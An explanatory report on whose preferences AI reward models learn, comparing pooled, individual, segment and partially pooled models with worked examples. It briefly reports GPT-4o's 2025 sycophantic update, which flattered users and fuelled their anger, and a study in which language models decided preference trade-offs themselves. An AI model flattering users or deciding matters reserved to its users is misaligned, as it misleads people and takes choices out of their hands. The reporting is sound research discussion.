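# Whose preferences an AI should learn: individual, population and segment models of choice

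## Choices, users and three levels of preference model

Preference learning means estimating what people want from the choices they make. Retailers use it to plan prices, recommender systems use it to rank the films or products they suggest, and developers of language models use it to train the models to give answers that people like. In each case the data come from many people who want different things, and most of them have provided only a little data. The system's developers therefore have to decide how much one person's choices count as evidence about another person.

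Suppose an assistant that books train tickets has to choose between a cheap train with one change and a more expensive direct train. Its user has faced the same choice three times before, and she took the cheap train twice and the direct train once. Ten thousand other users have each made a few choices of this kind, and overall they chose the direct train 70 percent of the time. The assistant could book the cheap train because she usually does, or the direct train because people usually do. It could also base its decision on what users similar to her chose.

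Peters and Ketter (2013), in *Towards autonomous decision-making*, studied software agents in roughly this position. They argued that such an agent often has more trouble working out what the user would count as a good decision than finding one. It also can't keep interrupting the user to ask, so it has to predict well from a few observations and hand high-stakes decisions back when its prediction is uncertain.

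A user could instead write down what she wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing AI agents that learned from a subject's choices with agents that followed a prompt the subject had written. Subjects had an incentive to write the prompt well. About half conveyed their preferences strictly better through choices, a quarter did better with prompts, and for the remaining quarter it made no difference. Prompts as informative as the choices seem to exist, but the subjects struggled to write them.

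### Choices and utilities

In the rest of this report, a choice means one recorded preference of one user, usually between two options (a pairwise choice). The common alternative is a rating, such as four stars out of five. Peters and Ketter prefer pairwise choices partly because people find them easier and partly because a system can often infer them from what users already do. Two people with the same preferences may also give different ratings, and ratings can't show that someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

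To get from choices to a model of what someone wants, the usual step is to give every option a utility, a number standing for how much a user values it. Nobody observes utilities directly. The model ties them to choices through probabilities: the wider the gap between two utilities, the more predictable the choice. The most common version is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write it, the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the utility difference:

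$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(u_A - u_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has utility 1.5 and B has 0.5, the user picks A with probability σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding ten to both utilities leaves the probability unchanged, since it depends only on their difference. A utility of 1.5 therefore means nothing on its own, and statisticians have to fix the zero by convention, for instance by making all the utilities sum to zero.

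Fitting the model runs the formula backwards. The fitting procedure searches for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. For the train passenger, with only two kinds of option, the answer drops straight out: two cheap trains in three trips gives a probability of 2/3, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.69 in favour of the cheap train. For the ten thousand others, 70 percent for the direct train gives a gap of about 0.85 the other way. (Circles are the exception. Utilities put all the options in a single order, so as Fang and colleagues point out, no set of them can reproduce a rock-paper-scissors pattern.)

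A choice probability such as the 70 percent can be read in two ways. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes both in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), its background paper for that year's economics prize. Psychologists read the probability as variation within a person, who may choose differently on different days. The economist Daniel McFadden instead treated each person's choice as fully determined. In his reading, the analyst is uncertain because they draw someone at random from the population and can't see all of that person's tastes.

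On the first reading, ten thousand people each take the direct train about seven times in ten. On the second, about seven thousand always take it and three thousand never do. The overall share is the same, but for an assistant booking one ticket the two worlds are very different. In the first, the passenger's own record adds nothing to the general figure. In the second, one past choice would settle the matter. (She has chosen both ways, so she at least wavers, and the truth lies somewhere short of the second extreme.)

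### How choices train a language model

A reward model, used in training AI systems, predicts from people's choices how much people will like an output. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the better one. Developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to these choices, using a trained scoring function instead of the table of utilities. The function takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, so it can score answers nobody has compared. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

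The harder they push against that penalty, the more the language model favors the answer most annotators prefer. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and annotators split on them 70 to 30. If the reward model captures that split exactly and training reaches its theoretical optimum, a push of strength 1 yields a language model that also gives the two answers 70 to 30. At strength 5 the ratio is about 69 to 1, so the model almost always gives the answer that only 70% of annotators preferred.

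This recipe doesn't take into account who made which choice. Each training record holds a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes the standard objective as dropping the annotator index. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare this to assuming a single user whose preferences are the population's average. Whoever collected the choices knew which annotator made them, so keeping track of people takes only an anonymous ID on each record.

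Treating annotators as interchangeable makes sense if their conflicts are only errors in judging the same truth, as the recipe assumes. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators want different things, fitting a reward model involves combining their preferences as well as estimating them, with trade-offs that nobody has explicitly chosen.

### Three levels

A pooled model is one population-level model fitted to everybody's choices as if they came from one person. A single reward model for all annotators is an example. A pooled model predicts what a person drawn at random would choose, so it gives the train passenger a 70 percent probability of choosing the direct train, the same as for anyone else.

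An individual model predicts a user's choices from her own past choices alone. In this example, it predicts that she will choose the cheap train with 67 percent probability. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each user's choices and keeps them all in a bank of reward models.

The segment model lies between the individual and population models. It predicts a user's choice from the choices of similar people, using segments, which are groups of users treated as sharing preferences. Suppose the passenger belongs to a segment that takes the cheap train 55 percent of the time. The segment model then predicts the cheap train too, though with much less confidence than a prediction based on her own three trips. The difficulty is deciding which users count as similar. A developer can define the groups in advance by attributes such as age, gender, education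 or country (demographic segments), or find them from patterns of choices without using attributes (inferred segments). One way to infer segments is with a mixture model, which assumes that each user belongs to one of a few unseen groups.

Which level predicts best depends on how much people differ and on how many choices each person has made, which is usually a small number. A sparse user is one with too few recorded choices to support a reliable individual model. PRISM, a public dataset of people's preferences among language model answers, is large for the field, yet the part that Raj used to train a reward model holds 26,876 pairs from 1,391 people. That is about 19 choices per person, spread over whatever topics they happened to discuss, which is little data for a personal model.

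Retail data had the same shortage much earlier. In 2003, Rossi and Allenby noted in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* that store-scanner records of household purchases rarely contain more than 20 observations per household in a product category.

### From the average consumer to different consumers

Marketing and econometrics (the statistical study of economic data) faced this problem first, and they began with pooled models. McFadden (2000) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, that before the 1960s economists who applied their theory to data mostly used totals for whole markets or countries. They explained these totals as the scaled-up behaviour of one "representative agent", and when the data didn't fit, they attributed the difference to measurement error. Their explanation left out the possibility that people might differ in ways the data didn't show.

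McFadden's model of the 1970s started from records of individual decisions, such as whether to travel by car, bus or subway. It split each person's utility into a part shared by everyone with the same observed attributes and a part specific to that person. With only two options, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. A later extension, the mixed logit model, averages over subpopulations that choose differently.

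Marketing researchers had a more practical reason to study differences between people. An economist estimating the average effect of a policy can treat those differences as a nuisance, but a firm deciding which households should get a coupon needs to know something about those households. In 1989 Kamakura and Russell, in *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*, split a market into segments that differed in brand preference and price sensitivity, and used the result to study competition between national brands and private labels. By the time of Rossi and Allenby's review, the field took it as a premise that customers differ and that firms must allow for this when they act.

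### Predicting and deciding

Rossi and Allenby divide the statistical work into three parts: how each person behaves, how people differ, and what action to take given the consequences of getting it wrong. Only the first two concern prediction. The phrase "whose preferences" tends to blur this distinction, because it can mean either *which people's data should predict this user's choices* or *whose preferences should decide what the system does*.

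The first of these can be tested by holding back some of the passenger's choices, predicting them from her own record, everybody's or her segment's, and seeing which predictions come closest. No such test exists for the second. If the passenger pays for her own ticket, the ten thousand strangers' data is only evidence about her and doesn't give them a say in her trip. If her employer pays, its preference for cheap tickets may well decide the booking, even though her own record better predicts what she would have picked.

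In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) showed that even when a representative agent's choices exactly match the total of everyone's choices, the agent can prefer one economic situation to another while every person it represents prefers the second. The example depends on prices and incomes, so it doesn't apply directly to a reward model that compares two answers. But it does show that reproducing people's choices isn't enough to make a model's preferences a reliable guide to what is better for them.

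Even perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences can leave a decision open. Suppose two people must choose one restaurant together, and they rate the first option 10 and 3 and the second 6 and 6. The first has the higher total, 13 to 12, but the second is better for the less happy person. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three language models 1,200 conflicts of this kind each. By default, the models settled the trade-off themselves, recommending a single option in 93 to 98 percent of cases when the prompt left open who should decide. They almost never did so when the user explicitly reserved that decision.

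The preferences that shape a language model have often been those of whoever was involved in training it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early account of the method from OpenAI, acknowledges this. Paid labellers supplied the choices, researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases, and OpenAI's customers sent the prompts that determined the training data. The paper does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

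Ordinary users now also supply preferences, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update of 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The thumbs may have been good evidence of what users would approve of in the moment, but using that approval to shape the model's behaviour was a separate decision. Even when a system serves only its current user, its developers have to decide whether her reaction now or her judgement a month later should count.

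## What a single model for everyone learns

When users differ, a pooled model ends up predicting the average of their choice probabilities. Barreto and colleagues write this down for a prompt x, two candidate answers y and y′, and a user H drawn at random from the population:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{H}\left[P(y \succ y' \mid x, H)\right]$$

The E stands for the average over users. Averaging keeps the overall level but discards how far individual users are from it.

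Suppose an assistant can give short or long answers. Of its users, 60 percent choose the short answer with probability 0.9, and the other 40 percent choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. This is correct for a user drawn at random, but no user chooses short answers 58 percent of the time.

If the assistant can't tell its users apart, the best it can do is give everyone short answers, which matches 58 percent of their choices. Mixing short and long answers in proportion to their popularity does worse, at about 51 percent. If the assistant knew which group each user belonged to, it could match 90 percent. The whole loss falls on the smaller group, because always giving short answers still matches 90 percent of the larger group's choices but only 10 percent of the smaller group's.

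Barreto and colleagues express the general point as a game in which a player tries to pick the answer a user will choose, either before or after learning who the user is. If p is a user's probability of choosing the short answer, a player who picks afterwards matches the user's choice with probability equal to the average of max(p, 1 − p) over users, here 0.9. A player who picks beforehand matches it with probability equal to the larger of the average p and 1 minus that average, here 0.58. Knowing the user never lowers the probability of a match, and raises it whenever some users have p above 0.5 and others have p below it.

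More data doesn't close the gap. With 100 choices from randomly drawn users, the estimate of 0.58 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and with a million choices about 0.05 percentage points. The estimate becomes more precise, but the model still matches 58 percent of choices. We also can't tell from the pooled figure that there is a gap, because, as with the train tickets, it would be the same if every user wavered between the options.

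### How pooling can reverse a ranking

In the short-answer case the pooled model at least gets the order right. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a utility gap of 2.20 in favour of short answers, and 0.1 to the same gap the other way, so short answers lead by 0.44 on average. The order can also come out wrong. Suppose 75 percent of users mildly prefer answer A and 25 percent strongly prefer answer B:

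| | Share of users | Probability of choosing A | Utility of A minus utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 75% | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| Strong minority | 25% | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| Average over users | | 0.53 | −0.34 |
| Pooled model | | 0.53 | +0.12 |

The pooled model ranks A first, by 0.12. Average utility favours B, by 0.34.

This happens because the logistic function flattens out near 0 and 1. Once someone almost never chooses A, disliking it even more barely changes their choices. If the minority disliked A enough to choose it only once in a thousand times, the average gap would widen from −0.34 to −1.09, but the pooled probability would fall only from 0.530 to 0.525. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar case in which 70 percent of users prefer one option by a utility gap of 1. The pooled model then ranks that option higher, however strongly the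 other 30 percent prefer the alternative.

The comparison makes the disputable assumption that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model infers how strong a preference is from how consistently a user chooses, but a user who chooses B 98 percent of the time might care a great deal or might just be careful. If the minority are only careful, −3.89 overstates how much they would lose, and A may be the better answer. Even strong preferences aren't automatically the ones to follow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) warn in *Distributional Preference Learning* that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

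Pooling everyone's preferences can hurt users whose needs differ from the majority's. For example, a company might train a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. If most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users then have a little less to read, but a few may miss information they need to afford college.

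Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing variable, here family income, hidden context. The term covers anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model, including who is choosing and what instructions they were following. The researchers tested the effect of instructions using a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52 percent of the time, and the harmlessness model did so 4 percent of the time. The pooled model did so 25 percent of the time, even though half its training data was judged only on harmlessness.

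### Pooled learning as a voting rule

With two options, the pooled model gives the higher rank to the one users choose more often. With more options, it follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry model produces this ranking if it has unlimited data, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and each option's utility can be set freely.

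The proof is short. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate against a random alternative equals its actual win rate, because otherwise changing its utility would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the option's utility, so the option with the higher actual win rate must have the higher utility. According to a survey by Halpern and colleagues, the key equation was already in Zermelo's work, and several people rediscovered it over the following decades. Those early versions assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had generated the choices. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues interpreted the result for language models, where the data come from people who disagree.

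Borda can rank an answer first even when most users prefer another one. Suppose 60 percent of users rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so it scores 0.6. Answer B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, so it scores 0.7 and comes first. Fitting the pooled model to these choices puts B ahead of A by about 0.31, which implies that 42 percent of users prefer A to B, when 60 percent do.

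This outcome is defensible because nobody ranks B last, while 40 percent of users rank A last, and Borda tends to reward answers acceptable to nearly everyone. Halpern and colleagues also report the standard complaint that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

It is harder to defend the role of C. Without it, A beats B by 60 to 40. If C is just a clumsier paraphrase of B, then adding a near-copy of B to the candidates has moved B from second place to first. Language models produce near-copies all the time, so the learned ranking can depend on how often each answer happened to turn up in the sample. (Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but someone then has to decide which answers count as close to each other.)

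The supporters of A can also manipulate the result. If they pretend to rank C above B, B's score falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. Annotators who know how a pooled model works therefore have a reason to misreport what they want.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility when individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a weak further condition holds. In the 75/25 case, the ranking reverses because many users are a little above the average and a few are far below it.

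### What anonymous choices leave out

A better fitting method can't recover average utility in general, because the data don't contain the necessary information. If each user is asked once, the 75/25 population produces the same data as a population in which every user chooses A with probability 0.53. Yet average utility favours B by 0.34 in the first population and A by 0.12 in the second. Telling them apart requires repeated choices from the same user or some other kind of evidence.

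Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can reduce average utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time. Even then, if each user makes only one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5, however many users take part. For large β, the worst-case distortion of pooled reward learning is at least about twice the lowest that any method can guarantee, and it can be far higher when training also penalises drift from the starting model. These results cover every conceivable population, though, so they are a poor guide to the distortion in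 a typical one.

Response times are one source of extra evidence, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover average utility from a single timed choice per anonymous user. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing, which again treats careful and careless people alike. In the paper's simulations, the pooled model's error stopped falling as the data grew, while the new method's error kept falling.

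Pooling did better in their test on real data, which used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The researchers compared each method's estimate with the average of the 98 individual models, on a scale where 1 means that the two weigh money and delay in the same proportion. The pooled model levelled off at about 0.993, and the response-time method reached 0.998. The pooled model was still biased, but in this case the bias was very small.

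### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a fix that needs neither timings nor user identities. It keeps the single model and changes only how developers fit it. The standard procedure uses cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model according to how improbable it made each recorded choice. This trains the model to reproduce the percentages of choices in the data. Their method, the sign estimator, instead uses a classification loss, which only counts how often the model gives the chosen option the higher utility.

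The majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility if users' deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that liking an answer more than average by some amount is exactly as common as liking it less by the same amount. Strong feelings on the two sides then cancel out. Whether an option's choice share is above or below 50 percent therefore reliably shows whether its average utility is higher, even though the percentage itself is not reliable. The bell-shaped distributions of taste that economists usually assume are symmetric in this way.

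Under symmetry, a pooled model that looked at one pair at a time would also get the order right. Problems start when a single set of weights has to cover many pairs, as in any real reward model. Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed features, the standard fit weights each user by the variance of their choices, so decisive users count for less. A user who picks A with probability 0.7 has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on that pair, while one who picks it with probability 0.02 has a variance of about 0.02.

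In one of their examples, with labels added, half of the users value detail at 2 and warmth at −1, and the other half value detail at 0 and warmth at 1. On average, detail is worth 1 and warmth 0. The users who like warmth have weaker preferences overall, so the standard fit gives them more weight and estimates that warmth is worth nearly a quarter as much as detail. With enough data, the sign estimator correctly gives warmth no weight.

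In a more realistic test, the researchers used 200 simulated people, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, estimated how likely each of them was to prefer one answer over another. The researchers fitted utilities to these estimates and treated the results as the true preferences. They then measured the angle between the true average preferences and the learned ones, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° to 41°. The share of pairs that the learned model ranked differently from the population's true average fell from about 12 percent to 8 percent. The method seems to tolerate some violation of its symmetry assumption, since the simulated population wasn't symmetric. However, real people's preferences may well be less regular than a language model's estimates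 of them, and an angle of 41° is still a large error.

The sign estimator doesn't correct the error in the 75/25 case. Three quarters of users have a gap 1.18 above the average and one quarter have a gap 3.55 below it, so the distribution is far from symmetric. A wins 53 percent of the choices, so the sign estimator also picks A.

Even a perfect estimate of average utility would lead the assistant to give everyone short rather than long answers, and 42 percent of choices would still go unmatched because everyone gets the same thing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two equally large groups want opposite answers, and any shared policy delivers half the utility of one that adapts to who is asking.

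A developer without user identities can at least represent the disagreement among annotators. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models whose votes split roughly as the annotators did. For the assistant, models carrying 58 percent of the votes would favour short answers and the rest long ones. The developer still wouldn't know which a given user prefers, but the assistant could offer both answers and let the user pick.

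### Where a pooled model is the right choice

People largely agree on many questions. For example, most users want correct arithmetic and code that runs. If everyone shares the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between users can't beat the best pooled model, and Barreto and colleagues' analysis implies that it will generally need more data to match the pooled model. A pooled model also works for users who have never made a choice, and it remains a sensible default until they have made enough choices to support a more personal model. It doesn't need a record of who chose what, so there is no preference profile to leak or misuse.

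A single model for everyone should also be the easiest kind to check. Testers have only one ranking to examine, and correcting a mistake in it corrects it for every user. With a separate model per person, they would have to sample users as well as prompts, and they could easily miss the few users whose models had gone wrong.

A reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank an answer above one that every annotator preferred, according to a result described in Halpern and colleagues' survey. This can happen because the model has to use the same weights for every pair. Developers can check a pooled model for this error by collecting the pairs on which all annotators agreed and counting how many the model ranks in the wrong order.

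## When pooling, personal models or segments predict best

A pooled model makes errors about a user because she differs from the average, while an individual model makes errors because a few choices are weak evidence of what she prefers. To compare the two errors, take a single preference, such as how strongly a user favours short answers over long ones, and treat each of her choices as a noisy measurement of it. Let s be the variance of the noise in one choice, n the number of choices she has made, and t the variance of the true preference across users. A model's error is the expected squared difference between its estimate and her true preference.

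The individual model averages a user's n independent readings, which divides the noise variance s by n, so its error is s/n. The pooled model gives every user the population average, which contains almost no noise if there are many users. Its error is about t, the mean squared distance of users from that average. As users make more choices, the individual model's error falls towards zero while the pooled model's error stays near t.

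Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derived exact figures for federated learning, in which hospitals or phones, for example, combine their models without sharing raw data. If M users have n readings each, the pooled model's error is:

$$\frac{s}{Mn} + t\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

The left-hand term is the noise that remains in the average. The right-hand term is slightly below t because the user is one of the M people in the average. When we set this sum equal to s/n, M cancels, so individual models are better once n exceeds s/t, regardless of the number of users.

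### A worked example

Suppose that s = 1 and t = 0.25, and each of 100 users has made two choices. The individual model's error is 1/2 = 0.50 and the pooled model's is about 0.25, so the pooled model predicts better. With four choices per user, the two errors are about equal.

We can express the example in choice probabilities by multiplying every variance by 0.2. Then 50 users pick the short answer about 70 percent of the time, and the other 50 pick it about 30 percent of the time. Within each half, users typically differ from the half's average by 10 percentage points. The pooled model's typical error is 22 percentage points, and the individual model's is 32.

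If the two halves are treated as segments, each gets its own pooled model, so the same formula applies, with the segment's 50 members in place of the 100 users and the variance within the segment in place of t. That variance is 0.05 in the original units. The error is 1/100 for sampling noise plus 0.05 × 49/50 for the remaining disagreement, or about 0.06, which corresponds to 11 percentage points. Individual models need more than 1/0.05 = 20 choices per user to predict better than the segment model.

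Smaller segments may contain less disagreement, but they also contain less data. Suppose a developer splits the 100 users into 20 segments of five, and the members of each segment agree perfectly. The error is then 1/10 = 0.10, which is worse than the 0.06 from two large segments whose members disagree a little. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound with the same trade-off for language models trained on segments. Adding segments raises the part of the bound due to noise and lowers the part due to disagreement. The noise part shrinks as each user makes more choices but not as more users join. Extra users improve a segment's average but don't reveal which segment a particular user belongs to.

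### The cost of wrong assignment

So far every user has been in the right segment. In the example, the variance between users is 0.25, of which 0.05 lies within segments, so the remaining 0.20 lies between them. Each segment's average is therefore √0.20, or about 0.45, from the overall average, and the two averages are about 0.89 apart. A user in the wrong segment gets an estimate that is off by this extra distance, which adds 0.89² = 0.80 to her expected squared error. If a fraction q of users are in the wrong segment, the average error is:

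$$0.06 + 0.80\,q$$

When 10 percent of users are in the wrong segment, the error is about 0.14. At 25 percent, it rises to 0.26, which is no better than pooling.

That standard is hard to meet when users have made only two choices. Suppose the system assigns each user to the segment that matches her two choices between short and long answers, and picks a segment at random when they conflict. It will put 30 percent of users in the wrong segment and predict less accurately than the pooled model. To do better, it needs more evidence about each user, usually her choices on other questions that correlate with her preference for short or long answers.

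The calculation assumes that the segment averages are correct, as they might be when a new user joins segments that the system learned from other people. If the misplaced users' choices also feed into the averages, the two averages move closer together and each mistake adds less error. The added error is then 0.80 × q × (1 − q), for a total of 0.21 at 25 percent. Even random assignment gives a total of only about 0.26, because two random halves of the population have nearly the same average, so the segment model becomes a pooled model with half the data.

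### Partial pooling

A system doesn't have to choose between a user's own data and everybody's. It can take a weighted average of the two, which statisticians call partial pooling. Let ω be the weight on the user's own average, with the rest on the population average. The noise in her own data contributes ω² × s/n to the error, and her distance from the population contributes (1 − ω)² × t. The sum is smallest when:

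$$\omega = \frac{nt}{nt + s}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{st}{nt + s}$$

With no choices, the weight is zero and the user's estimate is the population average. As she makes more choices, the weight approaches one. In the example, the weight is 0.5/1.5, so her two choices count for a third of the estimate and the population average for two thirds.

The resulting error is about 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the individual model and 0.25 for the pooled model. Mixing lowers the error because the two models go wrong for different reasons. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that the best mixture always beats a user's own data alone, however much data she has. It also never does worse than the pooled model, since a mixture can put all its weight on that model.

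| Choices per user | Individual | Pooled | Partial pooling | Correct segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Partial pooling needs no segments at all, only a record of who made which choice and estimates of s and t. A developer who wants to justify segments therefore has to show that they beat partial pooling, which is harder than beating the pooled model. At two choices per user, the segments in the example lose their advantage once about 13 percent of users are in the wrong one. Above about 16 choices, partial pooling beats even perfect segments. (The two also combine, since a system can pull each user towards her segment's average instead of the population's.)

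### What the averages hide

All these errors are averages over users, and Donahue and Kleinberg warn that the error may be much larger for someone far from the population average. For a user two standard deviations from it, a distance of 1 in the example, the pooled model's error is 1.00. Partial pooling has an error of 0.50, the same as the user's individual model, and the individual model is better for anyone farther from the average. If preferences followed a bell curve, about one user in twenty would be at least two standard deviations away.

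The formulas also assume that everyone has made the same number of choices. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with s = 10 and t = 1 in which two users have 5 readings each and a third has 25. The two light users each have an error of 2 alone and 1.5 if they pool with each other. When the heavy user joins them, their error rises to 1.55, even though the pool now holds 35 readings instead of 10. Most of those readings come from one person, so the average mostly reflects what that person wants. The heavy user also does slightly worse, with an error of 0.41 in the pool and 0.40 alone. If each user instead weights every other user's estimate separately and optimally, nobody loses when more people join.

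Real preferences also involve several features, such as length, warmth and detail, and a model might have to estimate a separate weight for each from the same few choices. For linear regression with D normally distributed features, the individual model's error is Ds/(n − D − 1) instead of s/n. With 10 features, the error is 1.25s at 19 choices, the average number per person in the PRISM data, and 10s at 12 choices. The formula is for numerical readings, so it applies only roughly to pairwise choices, but it suggests that individual models may need far more data than in the single-preference example.

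### Partial pooling on real ratings

Raj tested partial pooling on PRISM, whose participants scored individual answers from 0 to 100. The method uses one reward model for everyone and fits a straight line to convert its output into a given person's scores. The typical error was 25.52 points with the same line for everyone, 23.73 with a separate line for each person, and 23.33 with partial pooling.

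Partial pooling started to beat the common line at 5 ratings per person, whereas the separate lines needed 20 to match it. With about 3 ratings, though, partial pooling did worse than the common line. In theory, this can't happen when s and t are known, but Raj had to estimate them. Partial pooling improved predictions for 71.9 percent of raters and made them worse for 28.1 percent.

Most of the improvement came from learning how generously each person scored answers, which alone reduced the error by 7.46 percent, out of a total reduction of 8.58 percent. This adjustment can't change which of two answers the model ranks higher for a user, and the share of pairs it ranked correctly stayed at 68.34 percent. The experiment supports the formula but doesn't show that partial pooling helps a system pick better answers.

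The worked example has the same gap between estimating a preference and acting on it. Across all 100 users, the short answer wins half the time, so an assistant with a pooled model matches 50 percent of choices whichever answer it shows. An assistant that follows each user's own two choices, again with a coin toss when they conflict, matches 60 percent, although the individual model's squared error is twice the pooled model's. Partial pooling moves each individual estimate towards 50 percent but never past it, so the assistant makes the same picks and still matches 60 percent. With correct segments, it matches 70 percent. By this measure, segments stay ahead of partial pooling until 25 percent of users are in the wrong segment, compared with 13 percent by squared error. Imperfect segments may therefore be more useful than their squared error suggests to a developer who only needs to pick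 the better of two answers.

### How similar is similar enough

The worked example comes with its segments already drawn. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, describe a method that decides which users are similar enough to share data. It first fits a Bradley–Terry model to each user's own choices. This gives an estimated list of preference weights, written θ̂, and a margin of error c that depends on how well her choices cover the different features. It then connects users 1 and 2 if:

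$$\lVert \hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta_2 \rVert < \gamma - \alpha\,(c_1 + c_2)$$

The left-hand side is the distance between the two estimates. The threshold γ sets how different two users may be, and α, which is at least 1, makes the method more cautious when the estimates are uncertain. Finally, the method pools each user's choices with those of everyone directly connected to her and fits a new model to the combined data. Each user therefore gets a group of her own, and these groups can overlap.

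With γ = 0 nobody is connected, and the method uses only the user's own data. A wider threshold brings in more data, but also more people who want something else. Liu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the utility a user loses when the system acts on the learned model instead of her true preferences. If the choices cover all features reasonably evenly, the bound is, up to constants and logarithms:

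$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \gamma\sqrt{\eta}\right)$$

Here d is the number of features, λ measures how much each choice reveals about the least-covered feature, N is the number of choices in the pooled data, and η is the share of them that come from users with different preferences. The term 1/√N is the noise, and γ√η is the bias from including those users. If coverage is uneven, the total information about the least-covered feature replaces N. For example, a thousand choices about length reveal little about a user's preferences for warmth.

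Suppose a user has made 100 choices. On her own data, the part in brackets is 1/√100 = 0.10. If the method connects her to nine users with the same preferences and 100 choices each, that value falls to 0.03. If a threshold of 0.2 also connects her to ten users with different preferences, the noise falls to 0.02 but the bias is 0.14, for a total of 0.16. By this bound, which describes the worst case, she would have been better off with only her own 100 choices.

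If the developer knows the smallest gap between users who really differ, the best bias-free threshold equals that gap. The gap is usually unknown, so Liu and colleagues suggest a cautious estimate. They take the users whose preferences differ from the target user's by more than the margins of error, subtract those margins from each distance, and use the smallest result as the threshold. This keeps out most users who really differ from the target user, but it also excludes some who don't.

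The margins of error create a problem for users with few recorded choices. Such a user has a large margin of error c, which can make the right-hand side of the rule negative, so the method connects her to nobody. She is left with an individual model, although users like her most need other people's data.

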